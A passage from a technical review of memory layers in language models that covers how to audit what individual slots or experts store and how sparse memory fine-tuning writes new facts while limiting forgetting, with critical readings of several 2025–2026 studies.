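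For about 100 facts in each of five trained models, Niu identified the expert that received the most weight when the model answered a direct question about the fact. This expert typically received between 93% and 98% of the weight. Suppressing it on every pass cut recall to 16.9% on average, with a range of 2% to 46% across the five models. Suppressing it only on the first pass left recall at 80.8%, because the model reads the same expert again on later passes. Recall stayed at 100% when Niu suppressed a different expert and was 98.8% when Niu suppressed a random site outside the memory.

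This is good evidence that the model needs one particular expert to recall a fact. The comparison with a different expert adds less than it seems to, because the model uses only two of the 128 experts at a time and may never have selected the one Niu suppressed for comparison. The controls also don't show whether other facts depend on the first expert, though some almost certainly do, because each expert serves about 312 facts on average. The test therefore traces a fact only to an expert that serves hundreds of others, which is too coarse for an engineer who wants to correct one birthplace.

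Niu's other experiments show how easily this kind of test can mislead. Zeroing the router, which only selects experts and has about 0.15% as many parameters as the memory store, cut recall to 1.3%. Zeroing the experts themselves cut it to 2.0%. As with Engram, a large drop doesn't show whether a component holds facts or only leads the model to them. Removing the memory's entire output left recall at 33%, compared with 16.9% after suppressing one expert. The two figures come from different sets of facts, but the expert that replaced the suppressed one might have caused some of the damage in the single-expert test.

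Partial damage can also go unnoticed. After Niu deleted a random 25% of the experts' parameters, the models still recalled 99.7% of the facts, but their accuracy on new questions that combined two facts fell from 80.7% to 52.4%. A test on Curie's core set should therefore include questions that use her birthplace without asking for it, such as which river flows through the city where she was born.

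The setting was deliberately artificial, and Niu doesn't claim that the results carry over to models trained on ordinary text. A product-key layer would make the test much more precise, since blanking 200 slots in a table of a million removes 0.02% of the values, while suppressing one of Niu's experts removes 0.8% of the memory. But the test could also miss part of the fact more easily, because a product-key layer with four heads can spread each read across as many as 128 slots, while Niu's models take nearly everything they read from one expert.

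## Auditing what a given slot does

An auditor starts with a slot number and wants to know what the slot does. If the model read slot 300,000 while answering "Warsaw", the slot might hold Curie's birthplace, something about Polish cities in general, or part of the grammar of sentences that contain "born in". A good description of the slot predicts when the model reads it and how its value changes the output. How specific that description can be depends partly on how often the model uses the slot.

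### How often the model reads one slot

If a memory has 1,048,576 slots and each token reads 128 of them, the model reads an evenly used slot once every 8,192 tokens. Training on a trillion tokens, as Berges and colleagues did, then produces about 122 million reads of that slot. (Their best models have three memory layers that share one pool, which would triple the figure if each layer made 128 reads.)

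A rare fact might appear 1,000 times in the training text, in sentences of 20 tokens. Even if all four heads read the slot at every token in those sentences, the fact would account for only 80,000 reads, or less than 0.07% of the total, so the slot can't be reserved for it. The slot could still have a single meaning, but that meaning would have to occur in text about as often as a fairly common word.

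With 64 million slots and the same 128 reads per token, a model that spread its reads evenly would read each slot once every 524,288 tokens, or about 1.9 million times over the trillion tokens. The rare fact could then account for up to 4% of the slot's reads.

Uneven use can make a bigger difference. A slot that the model reads a thousandth as often as the average gets about 122,000 reads in the smaller memory and 1,900 in the larger one, so a single rare fact could account for most of them. An auditor looking for individual facts should probably look among these rarely used slots, but developers generally want few of them because idle slots waste capacity. Zhao and Jones add a training term that encourages the layer to spread its reads evenly across all the half-keys in each stretch of text. This makes better use of the table, but it also tends to make each slot serve more purposes.

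The rows of a hashed n-gram table are read unevenly because some phrases are more common than others. During its training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read the average row about 2.8 million times, but it would have read a row used only for rare phrases far less often.

These counts ignore the weight on each read, however. A model could read a slot 122 million times but draw on it heavily only when the text is about Curie. The arithmetic therefore rules out a slot that the model reads only for one rare fact, but not a slot that matters only for that fact. To check for the second kind, an auditor has to look at how much the slot contributes at each read.

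### From reads to a tested description

*The Expert Strikes Back* describes a way to label whole experts in mixture-of-experts models, and most of it can be adapted to slots:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and save the size of the slot's contribution at every read.
2. Collect the passages with the largest contributions, along with a random sample of the others.
3. Have a person or a language model propose a one-sentence description, based on these passages and on the words that the contribution favours.
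4. Give the description to a second judge, who uses it to guess which of a set of new passages draw on the slot.
5. Change the slot's value and check whether the model's predictions change where the description implies that they should.

For step 1, the researchers multiplied an expert's router weight by the length of its output vector, because the router can select an expert that then outputs almost nothing. A plain value vector has a fixed length, so for a single slot the weight $s_i$ alone ranks its contributions correctly. For a gated slot, the auditor needs the length of the contribution after the gate and projection.

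If reads are spread evenly across slots, collecting 20 reads of one slot takes about 164,000 tokens in a million-slot memory and 10.5 million tokens in a 64-million-slot memory. In the larger memory, a slot read a thousandth as often as average would require about 10 billion tokens. One pass over the text collects reads for every slot at once, so this is practical for common slots, but the rarely used slots that might hold individual facts are the hardest to describe.

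The random sample in step 2 guards against descriptions that fit only the most extreme cases. In 100 million tokens, the model reads an evenly used slot about 12,000 times, so the 20 strongest reads are less than 0.2% of the total. Those 20 passages might all be about physicists' birthplaces while most of the slot's total contribution comes from unrelated text. *The Expert Strikes Back* gave its labelling model only the 20 strongest passages and the three words that the expert promoted most at its strongest moments.

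For step 4, a second language model had to sort ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts in the same layer were active. The researchers labelled every expert in 14 layers across three models, and most of the labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Those are good scores, but answering "yes" to all 20 passages would score 0.67. The negative examples also came from experts with quite different functions, so a vague description might be enough to separate the two sets.

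In a product-key memory, the negative examples should include passages for which the model reads other slots in the same row or column. Those slots share a half-key with the audited slot, so a description such as "text about physicists" might fit them equally well. If the judge can't use the description to distinguish the slot from these neighbours, it probably applies to the whole row or column, and the auditor still doesn't know what is special about the slot.

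*The Expert Strikes Back* did not carry out step 5. In the target-word tests described earlier, the researchers calculated each expert's contribution, but they didn't remove an expert and measure what changed. They do recommend removal tests to anyone who relies on the labels.

The auditor can zero a slot's value and measure the change in the log-probability of the words the slot favours. One slot among 128 will often have a small effect, so it makes sense to average over many passages. The auditor should repeat the test on passages where the model reads the slot but which don't fit the slot's description. If the effect is just as large there, the description leaves out something the slot does.

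### Slots with a record of what went in

The clearest slot descriptions come from Zhao and Jones's memory, where a slot's label is what it most recently stored. The layer pairs the query at each token with the value of the next token, so after the model reads the number 964876, the slots that the "9" addresses hold information about the "6" that follows.

In the log of the hidden-number test described earlier, the model read eight slots in each of two layers for every digit of its answer, or 96 in total. About two thirds of these reads found the digit the model needed. For the first digit, only seven of the 16 reads did, and the rest found digits from other hidden numbers or fragments of ordinary prose. The model still gave the correct number. Zhao and Jones conclude that agreement across several slots makes up for errors in individual ones.

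This is only an illustration. The main text traces one answer, from a model that had read the same text four times. (After a single reading, accuracy was often below 10%.) Zhao and Jones didn't change any of the slots to test whether the answer would change too. Replacing the stored "6" with a different digit would be an easy way to check.

They also examined a gate that controls how much the layer relies on its memory:

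$$o_t=g_t\,\hat v_t+(1-g_t)\,v_t$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is what the memory returns at token $t$, $v_t$ is a value computed directly from the hidden state, and $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. They plotted $g_t$ for the Wikipedia article on Sakana AI, the company where they work, which the model had not seen in training. In the lower memory layer, the gate stayed high almost throughout. In the upper layer, it rose mainly at rare names such as "David Ha" and "Llion Jones". The plot covers only one article, and because the gate scales everything the memory returns, it can't show what any particular slot does.

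These slots are so easy to label partly because they are rarely reused. A text of 4,096 tokens produces only one read for every eight slots. If the model spreads its reads fairly evenly, most of the slots it uses hold material from a single place in the text. By contrast, a slot in an ordinary product-key memory might have been read 122 million times. When several tokens write to the same slot in one update, the layer averages their changes.

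### Descriptions of addresses

In *Lngram v2*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked their descriptions on many more cases, but they described addresses instead of stored content. Their design succeeds Lngram, which computes its addresses from the hidden state. Each memory layer in the model they analysed has 128 routes. At every token, each route reduces the hidden state to four numbers and keeps only their signs, which gives one of 16 codes. The codes from the last two and last three positions then select rows from that route's own tables.

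The model handles images as well as text and has about 2 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues used 7,000 photographs to look for links between individual codes in two memory layers and things in the pictures, such as people, vehicles or animals. They found 16,304 candidate links and could check 14,002 of them on another 3,000 photographs. Of the links checked, 9,220 (66%) were confirmed. The rate was higher for links between a code and an object in the same part of the picture, at 83% and 85% in the two layers.

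The links are reproducible, but most of the published examples are weak descriptions of their codes. The strongest of the 15 examples links code 10 on route 75 of the earlier layer to giraffes. When this code appeared, the probability of a giraffe was 21.7%, well above the 2.4% baseline, but the label "giraffe" would still be wrong almost four times out of five. Codes 9 and 11 on the same route are linked to horses and zebras, so the route may distinguish several kinds of large animal without having a code specific to any one of them. Zheng and colleagues selected these examples partly because their probabilities were relatively high.

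Combinations of codes carry much more information. The researchers used all 128 codes to predict what was in a picture, and measured the improvement in accuracy over a baseline that used details such as image source and position. The improvement was 66% to 84% of what the full hidden state gave. When they instead added up the separate effects of the codes, it was 32% to 55%. An auditor who correctly described each code on its own would therefore still miss much of what the codes represent together.

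A code is also only part of an address, so fixing the current code on one route still leaves 16 possible rows in the two-code table and 256 in the three-code table. The giraffe link therefore applies to a group of 272 rows and doesn't show what any of them adds to the hidden state. The only intervention switched off entire memory layers, so it didn't test the role of individual codes or rows. With both layers off, the most likely next token changed for 6 of 48 pictures.

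The same work gives auditors a reason to repeat their checks after further training. Zheng and colleagues compared successive saved versions of the model on the same images. In the deeper memory layer, about 30% of the three-code addresses for image tokens changed from one version to the next. In a model whose vision and language parts were still adapting to each other, 62% changed. So a description of when the model reads a row can go out of date even if nobody edits the row.

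Engram doesn't have this problem, because its hash is fixed. The gate plots by Cheng, Tian and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show when the model lets the retrieved rows through. The gates opened at names and at set phrases such as "By the way", in both English and Chinese. But the model computes eight gate values per token, and the researchers could not interpret the pattern in some of them. They also did not score the gates they selected or test the pattern on new text. As in Zhao and Jones's memory, each gate applies to everything the module retrieves at that token, so the plots don't show what any one row contains.

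### What larger experts suggest

None of these three studies measured how many unrelated things activate each slot of an ordinary trained product-key memory or each tiny expert in PEER. Standard mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are much larger than a slot and contain many neurons each, provide indirect evidence on whether sparse access during training leads to units with clearer meanings.

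*The Expert Strikes Back* compared neurons inside experts with neurons in dense layers across 12 models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX syntax, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the concept from the activations of between 1 and 64 neurons. Classifiers using one neuron were often almost as good as those using many in mixture-of-experts models, but usually much worse in dense models. Size alone does not seem to explain the difference, since OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo model with 7 billion. Sparser routing was also associated with better results. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, outperformed Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

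These tests start from a concept and look for a neuron, which is the reverse of an audit. They can show that a neuron tracks closing brackets without showing that it ignores everything else. The comparison may also favour experts, because the researchers kept the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert. They tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, which could make the concepts easier to separate.

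The paper suggests that extreme sparsity may be the key to fully monosemantic models, and cites PEER as an example of the trend. But the sparsest model in its tests uses one expert in 16, while a million-slot memory with 128 reads uses one slot in 8,192. That is 512 times sparser, so applying the trend to slots is a very large extrapolation.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) offers a possible mechanism. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions. The features then interfere, because activating one slightly activates others. Chaudhari and colleagues trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the other networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.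 Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, so they had less superposition. Features in different experts couldn't interfere in this way because they didn't share dimensions.

The dense network, however, consistently reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The result is also more about the number of experts than about sparse access, since the networks with experts all used 20% to 25% of them at a time. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean that a model's features overlap less. Features can be perfectly separate while each neuron still takes part in several of them, and in that case someone examining the neurons one by one would find them as confusing as before.

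A third study is closer to an audit because it starts from the experts themselves. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, each with about a million features, on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature's activation. They counted an expert as one that "dominates" a feature if it supplied, on average, at least 20% of the contributions to that feature.

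Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, so most features have a fairly clear source. The mapping from experts to features is less clear, because each expert dominated about 9,000 to 11,000 features on average. Some of these sets had a recognisable theme. For expert 50 in layer 30, 86.7% of the sampled features related to Java programming, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts. Expert 72, however, combined algorithms and data structures with exercise and health, which have no obvious connection.

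Expert 72 also shows why an audit needs whole passages. When Zhuo and colleagues listed the tokens that the router most often sent to this expert, they got words such as "the" and "and". Giving more weight to distinctive tokens helped, but the list still missed most of the expert's specialization in algorithms. One relevant feature responds only to "<=" in a binary search, a role nobody could guess from the symbol alone. An access log that stores slot numbers next to isolated tokens would have the same weakness.

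Router weights were also a poor guide to contributions. In layer 30, the largest of the eight router weights averaged 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the total on average. Zhuo and colleagues did not remove any experts, so it remains a hypothesis that editing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates.

### From an expert to a single slot

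The model uses each slot, like each expert, for only some of its inputs, which could similarly let training keep unrelated material apart. But Expert 72 is a small network, so it can produce one output for a binary search and another for an exercise routine. A plain slot, however, adds the same vector on every read, and only the vector's weight changes. If a slot is used for both Curie's birthplace and the chemical symbol for tin, it pushes the model towards both answers whenever either subject comes up.

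Training might favour slots with a single meaning, because it would penalise the unwanted push from a slot with several. But the model reads up to 127 other slots at the same time, and these could cancel that push, so the layer's total output could be correct even if few individual slots had a sensible description. We can't infer from measurements on experts which outcome training produces in slots. A tiny expert has slightly more control over what it adds, since its input vector can turn it off for some inputs. A gated slot has more still, because the gate can suppress different parts of its value in different contexts. This would make it easier for a gated slot to serve several purposes, and harder for an auditor to describe it.

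Zhuo and colleagues' method would carry over to a product-key layer almost unchanged, because the layer's output is also a weighted sum. Suppose an auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the output $y$ of a memory layer with plain values. For a feature with encoder vector $w$ and constant $b$, the activation before any cutoff is

$$w\cdot y+b=b+\sum_{i\in I}s_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$$

where $I$ contains the slots that the layer reads and $s_i$ is the weight of slot $i$. The number $w\cdot v_i$ doesn't depend on the text. The auditor could therefore calculate it once for every pair of slot and feature, and list which features each slot raises or lowers. If most slots strongly affected only a few related features, that would be good evidence that they have coherent meanings. If slots that the model often reads together had large effects that cancelled, it would be more sensible to audit them as a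 group.

The features would have their own problems. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders reconstruct the layer's output imperfectly and can split one concept across several features. Ye and colleagues' annotator could not interpret most of the autoencoder features examined. The list would also describe only a slot's effect on the layer's output, before later layers process it. To find out whether a slot changes the model's answers as its description predicts, the auditor would still have to change the value and run the model.

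## Writing new facts into selected slots

An engineer can train a slot to hold new information even when nobody can describe what it already holds. In a dense model, training on new facts tends to damage old abilities because the weights that change also help process everything else. In October 2025, Lin and colleagues proposed sparse memory fine-tuning to limit this damage, known as catastrophic forgetting. The method trains only the values of a few hundred or a few thousand slots at a time and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

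### One update, step by step

The method needs a model that already has a memory layer, along with the background record of slot reads that TF-IDF scores require. This record doesn't change during fine-tuning, so developers can store it with the model. For each batch of new text, training then runs as follows:

1. Run the batch through the model and count how often it reads each slot, ignoring padding.
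2. Rank the slots by TF-IDF score against the background record.
3. Mark the top $t$ slots as trainable.
4. Compute the prediction error on the batch and its gradient with respect to the values of the marked slots.
5. Change those values by one step of gradient descent, then repeat the procedure with the next batch, which gets its own list of slots.

The keys, the query networks, the gate and its projection, the attention layers, the dense layers and all the other values stay frozen. Slots outside the top $t$ still contribute to the model's output in step 4, but they don't learn from it. Lin and colleagues implement this by replacing the table of values $V$ with

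$$V'=m\odot V+\mathrm{sg}(V)-\mathrm{sg}(m\odot V)$$

where $m$ is 1 for trainable slots and 0 for the rest, and sg tells the training software to treat a quantity as a constant. The first and last terms cancel, so $V'$ has the same numbers as $V$, but gradients can flow only through $m\odot V$.

The ranking uses only the current batch and the background record, so the engineer doesn't have to mark the boundaries between subjects.

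### What a single step writes

The arithmetic of step 5 shows what ends up in the slots. At token $r$, the layer computes the weighted sum $y_r=\sum_i s_{i,r}v_i$. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $y_r$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, plain gradient descent changes the value of a trainable slot by

$$\Delta v_i=-\eta\sum_r s_{i,r}\,g_r$$

At any one token, all the trainable slots receive the same correction, scaled by how strongly the model read each one, so the step doesn't put Curie's name in one slot and Warsaw in another. Slots differ in content only because the model reads them at different tokens or with different weights.

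By the same arithmetic, a fact learned from a statement carries over to a question only if the question reads a trainable slot that the statement also read. Suppose the statement's key token reads slots A, B and C with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A and C are trainable. If the question later reads A with weight 0.4 and B with weight 0.6, it receives a correction of $0.4\times0.5\times(-\eta g)=-0.2\,\eta g$. Making B trainable would add $0.6\times0.3\times(-\eta g)=-0.18\,\eta g$. If only C had been trainable, the question would have received no correction, because it doesn't read C.

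If a head spreads its weight evenly over 32 slots, each slot contributes a product of less than a thousandth. A few slots with large weights for both texts can therefore matter more than hundreds with small weights. These small products may also help explain why Lin and colleagues could use learning rates of 2 and 5, even though a rate of 2 with the same kind of optimiser completely broke an ordinary dense model.

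### A thousand facts and 1,824 passages

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained with a million-slot memory in place of the dense layer in block 12 of 22. For comparison, they trained a dense model of the same design separately with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them.

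In the first experiment, Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 TriviaQA questions into statements and trained the models on them one after another, filling each batch with 64 paraphrases of a single statement. They gave each paraphrase its own padded sequence, because a model that sees several in one sequence can copy the later ones from the first. With $t=500$, each step trained about 0.05% of the slots, or 512,000 parameters.

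Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions. The model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. Since the final test covered all 1,000 facts, most of the early ones must have survived the later updates, although the researchers didn't break the results down by when each fact was learned.

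The dense model's NaturalQuestions score probably started at only about 0.14, since seven runs with learning rates too low to teach it anything all ended there. An 89% fall from that level is only about 0.12 points. The same runs scored 0.36 on the TriviaQA questions, so the model already knew some of the "new" facts, at least in part. For those, training may have strengthened an existing answer rather than written a new one.

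The second experiment used 100 questions from SimpleQA and the Wikipedia articles cited for them, split into 1,824 passages. Each batch contained different synthetic rewritings of one passage, and the model took one gradient step per passage. Because a passage contains more information than a single fact, Lin and colleagues raised $t$ to 10,000. In this experiment, the best full fine-tuning and LoRA runs learned as much as the sparse method but still forgot more.

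Each step changes only a few slots, but the whole run may change many. With one step per fact, the first experiment made 500,000 slot selections, enough to cover almost half the table if no slot had come up twice. The second made 18.24 million, so the average slot would have changed about 17 times. Lin and colleagues didn't report how many different slots changed in total. To trace a slot's changes to particular passages, an auditor would need to keep the list of selected slots from every step, because comparing the first and last versions of the table would show only the combined effect.

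### Why the memory layer is not enough

The most useful ablation applied ordinary full fine-tuning to the memory model. Its loss on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, ended at 3.87, while the dense model's was about 1.5 before training. A memory layer therefore does not prevent forgetting by itself, and most of the protection comes from restricting which parameters training can change.

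Lin and colleagues then relaxed that restriction in stages. When they trained every slot that a batch read, the model learned the facts about as well as when they trained only the top 500, but it forgot more. The same happened when they chose the top 500 by raw read counts. With $t=50$, ranking by raw counts was clearly worse on both the new facts and the old abilities. The ranking matters more when $t$ is small because the list is likely to include fewer of the slots that the question will read.

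Using NaturalQuestions as the background text gave about the same results as using web text. When the background was the TriviaQA training questions themselves, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more, because the ranking no longer steered updates away from slots that other subjects use.

Using NaturalQuestions as the background didn't protect NaturalQuestions any better, probably because the formula barely lowers the score of a slot that only one background batch reads. With 1,000 background batches, the log factor is 6.91 for a slot that no batch reads and 6.22, only 10% less, for a slot that one batch reads. The ranking therefore protects slots that many questions use, but gives almost no protection to a slot that matters for just one. Lin and colleagues suggest giving more weight to any non-zero count.

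This is a significant weakness for anyone who cares about individual facts. The ranking scores a slot that holds an obscure fact almost the same as an empty one, and may even rate it as an ideal place to write. The model could lose many such facts without any drop in its average score on common questions.

Lin and colleagues didn't compare their method with training a similarly small, well-chosen set of neurons in a dense layer. Some of the benefit might come simply from changing few parameters per step, so it's hard to say how much requires a lookup table.

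### The optimiser

In the main comparison, the sparse method used SGD and the two baselines used AdamW, because each method performed best with that optimizer. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its current gradient. AdamW rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients, carries over momentum from earlier steps, and shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Lin and colleagues mention that these features can interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways. One likely problem is that momentum or shrinkage could still move a slot that has no gradient at the current step.

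Because the methods used different optimisers, SGD rather than sparsity may have prevented the forgetting. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when every method used AdamW, but they give no figures. Their appendix gives results for the baselines with SGD, and the table shows the strongest learners among them.

| Method (SGD) | F1 on the 1,000 facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions | GSM8K loss |
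|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, rate too low to learn | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rate 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

With SGD, the baselines forgot less than with AdamW but also learned less, and neither matched the sparse method, so the optimiser doesn't explain all of that method's advantage. However, the learning-rate search was coarse. For both baselines, the next rate tried after 0.2 was 2, which destroyed the model, and a rate in between might have done better. The memory model also started with higher scores than the dense one, so differences in final scores aren't due to fine-tuning alone.

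### Adding a memory to a finished model

Hardly anyone has a model that was pretrained with a memory layer, so it would be useful to add one afterwards. Gupta and colleagues tried this in May 2026 with Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small dense model. They put a separate memory of 16,384 slots at each of three layers and tested two ways of connecting it. One discards the original dense layer. The other keeps it and adds the memory's output, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ that starts at 0.01:

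$$\mathrm{output}=\mathrm{MLP}(h)+\alpha\,\mathrm{mem}(h)$$

A new memory contains nothing useful, so the first stage of training updated all the memory parameters on 50,000 chat responses, with the rest of the model frozen. The second stage used 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a four-choice medical exam, and updated only the 512 top-ranked slots per layer at each step. In some runs, marked "+S" in the table, $\alpha$ was also trainable.

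They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and by accuracy on TriviaQA. They chose the slots with either TF-IDF or their own score, described earlier, which they call KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence).

| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces dense layer, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
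| Memory replaces dense layer, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Added memory +S, KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Added memory +S, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Added memory with the KL rule gained 2.5 points on the exam with almost no forgetting. LoRA gained 4.6 points and full fine-tuning 5.4, but they raised perplexity by more than 17% and by 44%, and lost 6.3 and 9.3 points on TriviaQA. Replacing the dense layers was clearly a bad trade, with about one point gained on the exam and more forgetting on both measures than with any form of added memory. This makes sense, since the discarded layers contained knowledge that 50,000 chat responses could hardly restore. (Gupta and colleagues credit the same conclusion to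 Lin and colleagues, but that team pretrained its model with the memory already in place and never replaced a trained layer.)

The comparison with LoRA is limited because each method was run with only one training setting. LoRA learned almost twice as much as the memory method. With a lower learning rate or fewer steps, it might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues varied the settings of every method and compared the trade-offs, so their evidence against LoRA is stronger.

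Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the first training stage. The extra chat training in that stage might explain why perplexity fell below the original model's. But the stage probably contributed little to the exam gain, since added memory with TF-IDF also went through it and gained only 0.2 points.

This experiment is also weaker evidence about writing facts than the one with TriviaQA statements. The models were tested on exam questions they had not trained on, so a higher score could reflect medical knowledge or just greater familiarity with the exam's format. The 2.5-point gain is 25 more correct answers out of 1,000. The memory was also small. Each step trained 3% of a layer's slots, and over roughly 11,250 steps an average slot would have been selected about 350 times, so training may have changed most of the table.

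### Ranking slots by KL divergence

The KL score compares a slot's share of reads in the current batch with its share in background text, so it can favour slots that are read all the time on general text. One would therefore expect the model to learn more when slots are chosen by KL than by TF-IDF, but with more damage to shared knowledge.

The results partly fit this expectation. With added memory, KL gained 2.3 points more than TF-IDF on the exam when $\alpha$ was fixed and 0.9 points more when it was trainable. KL had no advantage when the memory replaced the dense layers. TriviaQA accuracy was 0.3 to 2.8 points lower with KL in all three designs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL keeps choosing the same heavily read slots, some of which may hold facts. They also say that KL keeps perplexity closer to the original, but it did not in the replacement design, and the largest difference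 was within the variation between runs.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026) is an earlier study by the same four authors using the same base model, so it can't count as independent confirmation. It tested an earlier version of KL that calculated a slot's background share from the number of batches in which the slot was read, rather than the number of reads. That version compares two different kinds of quantity, since a slot read once in a batch counts the same in the background as one read a hundred times. KL preserved NaturalQuestions performance less well than TF-IDF when the models trained on TriviaQA, but it stabilised training on SimpleQA.

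The April study deserves little weight. It presents its results only as curves, and its description of the set-up is inconsistent. It names HellaSwag as the training task in one place and TriviaQA in another, and gives the number of chat examples used for recovery as both 20,000 and 10,000. It also attributes the TriviaQA result to a constraint that keeps the model close to the background distribution, but the KL rule only determines which slots may change. For now, TF-IDF seems the safer default for protecting existing facts, and KL is an option if the model is learning too little.

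### A larger test, on hashed rows

Nobody appears to have repeated sparse memory fine-tuning on a much larger model with product keys. The closest large test is in Wu's *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), which used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and its table of hashed n-grams. Wu made every row that the training text addressed trainable, without ranking rows by TF-IDF, and froze everything else.

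The model learned word inflection in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic. Each language had 5,000 examples and used between about 51,000 and 150,000 rows. Wu compared this with two kinds of LoRA, one that trained the same adapter throughout and one that trained a new adapter for each language and then merged it into the model. To see how far each method disturbed the model on unrelated text, Wu measured the relative change in the hidden state $h$ just before the output step:

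$$\mathrm{drift}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_x\lVert h_{\mathrm{after}}(x)-h_{\mathrm{before}}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert h_{\mathrm{before}}(x)\rVert^2}}$$

| After seven languages | Table rows only | One LoRA throughout | New LoRA per language, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on maths and code | 26% and 15% | 97% and 39% | 64% and 35% |
| Maths problems solved (originally 71 of 128) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Programming problems solved (originally 51 of 64) | 55 | 52 | 55 |
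| Accuracy on the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Average rise in loss on earlier languages | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |

Training only the table disturbed the model least. Drift on maths problems reached 25% after the first language and then stayed roughly level, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. But the model learned the hard languages poorly. It got 13 of 64 Northern Sami test items right, compared with 31 or 32 for LoRA. It also forgot earlier languages as much as a single LoRA did. Training on later languages changed some of the rows that earlier ones used, including rows for the prompt format shared by every example.

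Merged LoRA did better on most measures of behaviour, so the table's advantage is mainly that it leaves the base model alone. Low drift isn't a direct measure of ability. Merged LoRA's maths score rose despite 64% drift, and much of the swing in maths scores came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. LoRA also trained far more parameters, 2.79 billion compared with the table's 8 to 24 million per language. All the results come from one random seed and one order of languages.

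In a second experiment, Wu added an empty table to Llama-3-8B, which has no built-in table. Drift was only 5% on maths and 7% on code. Gupta and colleagues also saw the least forgetting when they added a memory and kept the original layers, so adding a new store may generally be safer than rewriting a part the model already depends on.

Cai and colleagues have edited single facts, rather than languages, making up to 5,000 successive edits to the n-gram table of a 68.5-billion-parameter model. These edits replaced existing answers rather than adding new ones.

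### Local changes to unreadable contents

Low forgetting is evidence that an engineer can write locally, and the architecture supports a stronger claim about some texts. Wu points out that if a text reads none of the changed rows, the model processes it exactly as before. The same holds for a product-key memory with frozen keys. Nothing before the first memory layer has changed, so that layer reads the same slots, and if those slots are unchanged, everything after them is too. An engineer with an access log from the original model and a list of the changed slots can therefore rule out any effect on a given text without testing it, which neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning allows.

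This guarantee is limited because few texts avoid every trained slot. If slots were evenly used and the 500 trained slots were a random sample, about 6% of tokens would read at least one of them, and almost every 100-token passage would contain such a token. Ranking by TF-IDF should reduce this a great deal, because it favours slots that general text rarely reads. But after 1,000 facts have been written, with up to half the table trained, the guarantee would probably cover very little text, and the engineer would have to rely on ordinary tests again.

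None of this makes the slots' contents readable. The record of an update provides valuable provenance by showing which text changed which slots and by how much, but it doesn't show what those slots did before. Each new value is the old vector plus a correction, so if slot 300,000 already helped the model recall the symbol for tin, writing Curie's birthplace there would mix the two. Neither the update record nor a good NaturalQuestions score would reveal this. Low forgetting is also compatible with a fact being spread over hundreds of slots, as we would expect from the arithmetic of a gradient step.

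A direct test would be to subtract one fact's recorded changes from the table and see whether the model loses that fact and keeps the others. Lin and colleagues didn't report such a test.

### Settings and signs of failure

Lin and colleagues found $t=500$ sufficient for the best results on single facts, although 25 was enough for some of them. Someone who wants an inspectable update should probably start with a low $t$ and raise it only until the model answers questions in wordings it hasn't trained on. A poor choice of slots does more harm when $t$ is low, so the background text needs to be chosen more carefully. The right number also depends on the size of the table. Training 500 of a million slots is proportionally the same as training about eight in one of Gupta and colleagues' memories, where they used 512.

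The learning rate involves a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues plotted two rates for the fact experiment, and the lower one, 2, preserved old abilities better while still matching or beating the baselines on the new facts. If held-out scores start to fall, it is sensible to lower the rate first, then reduce $t$.

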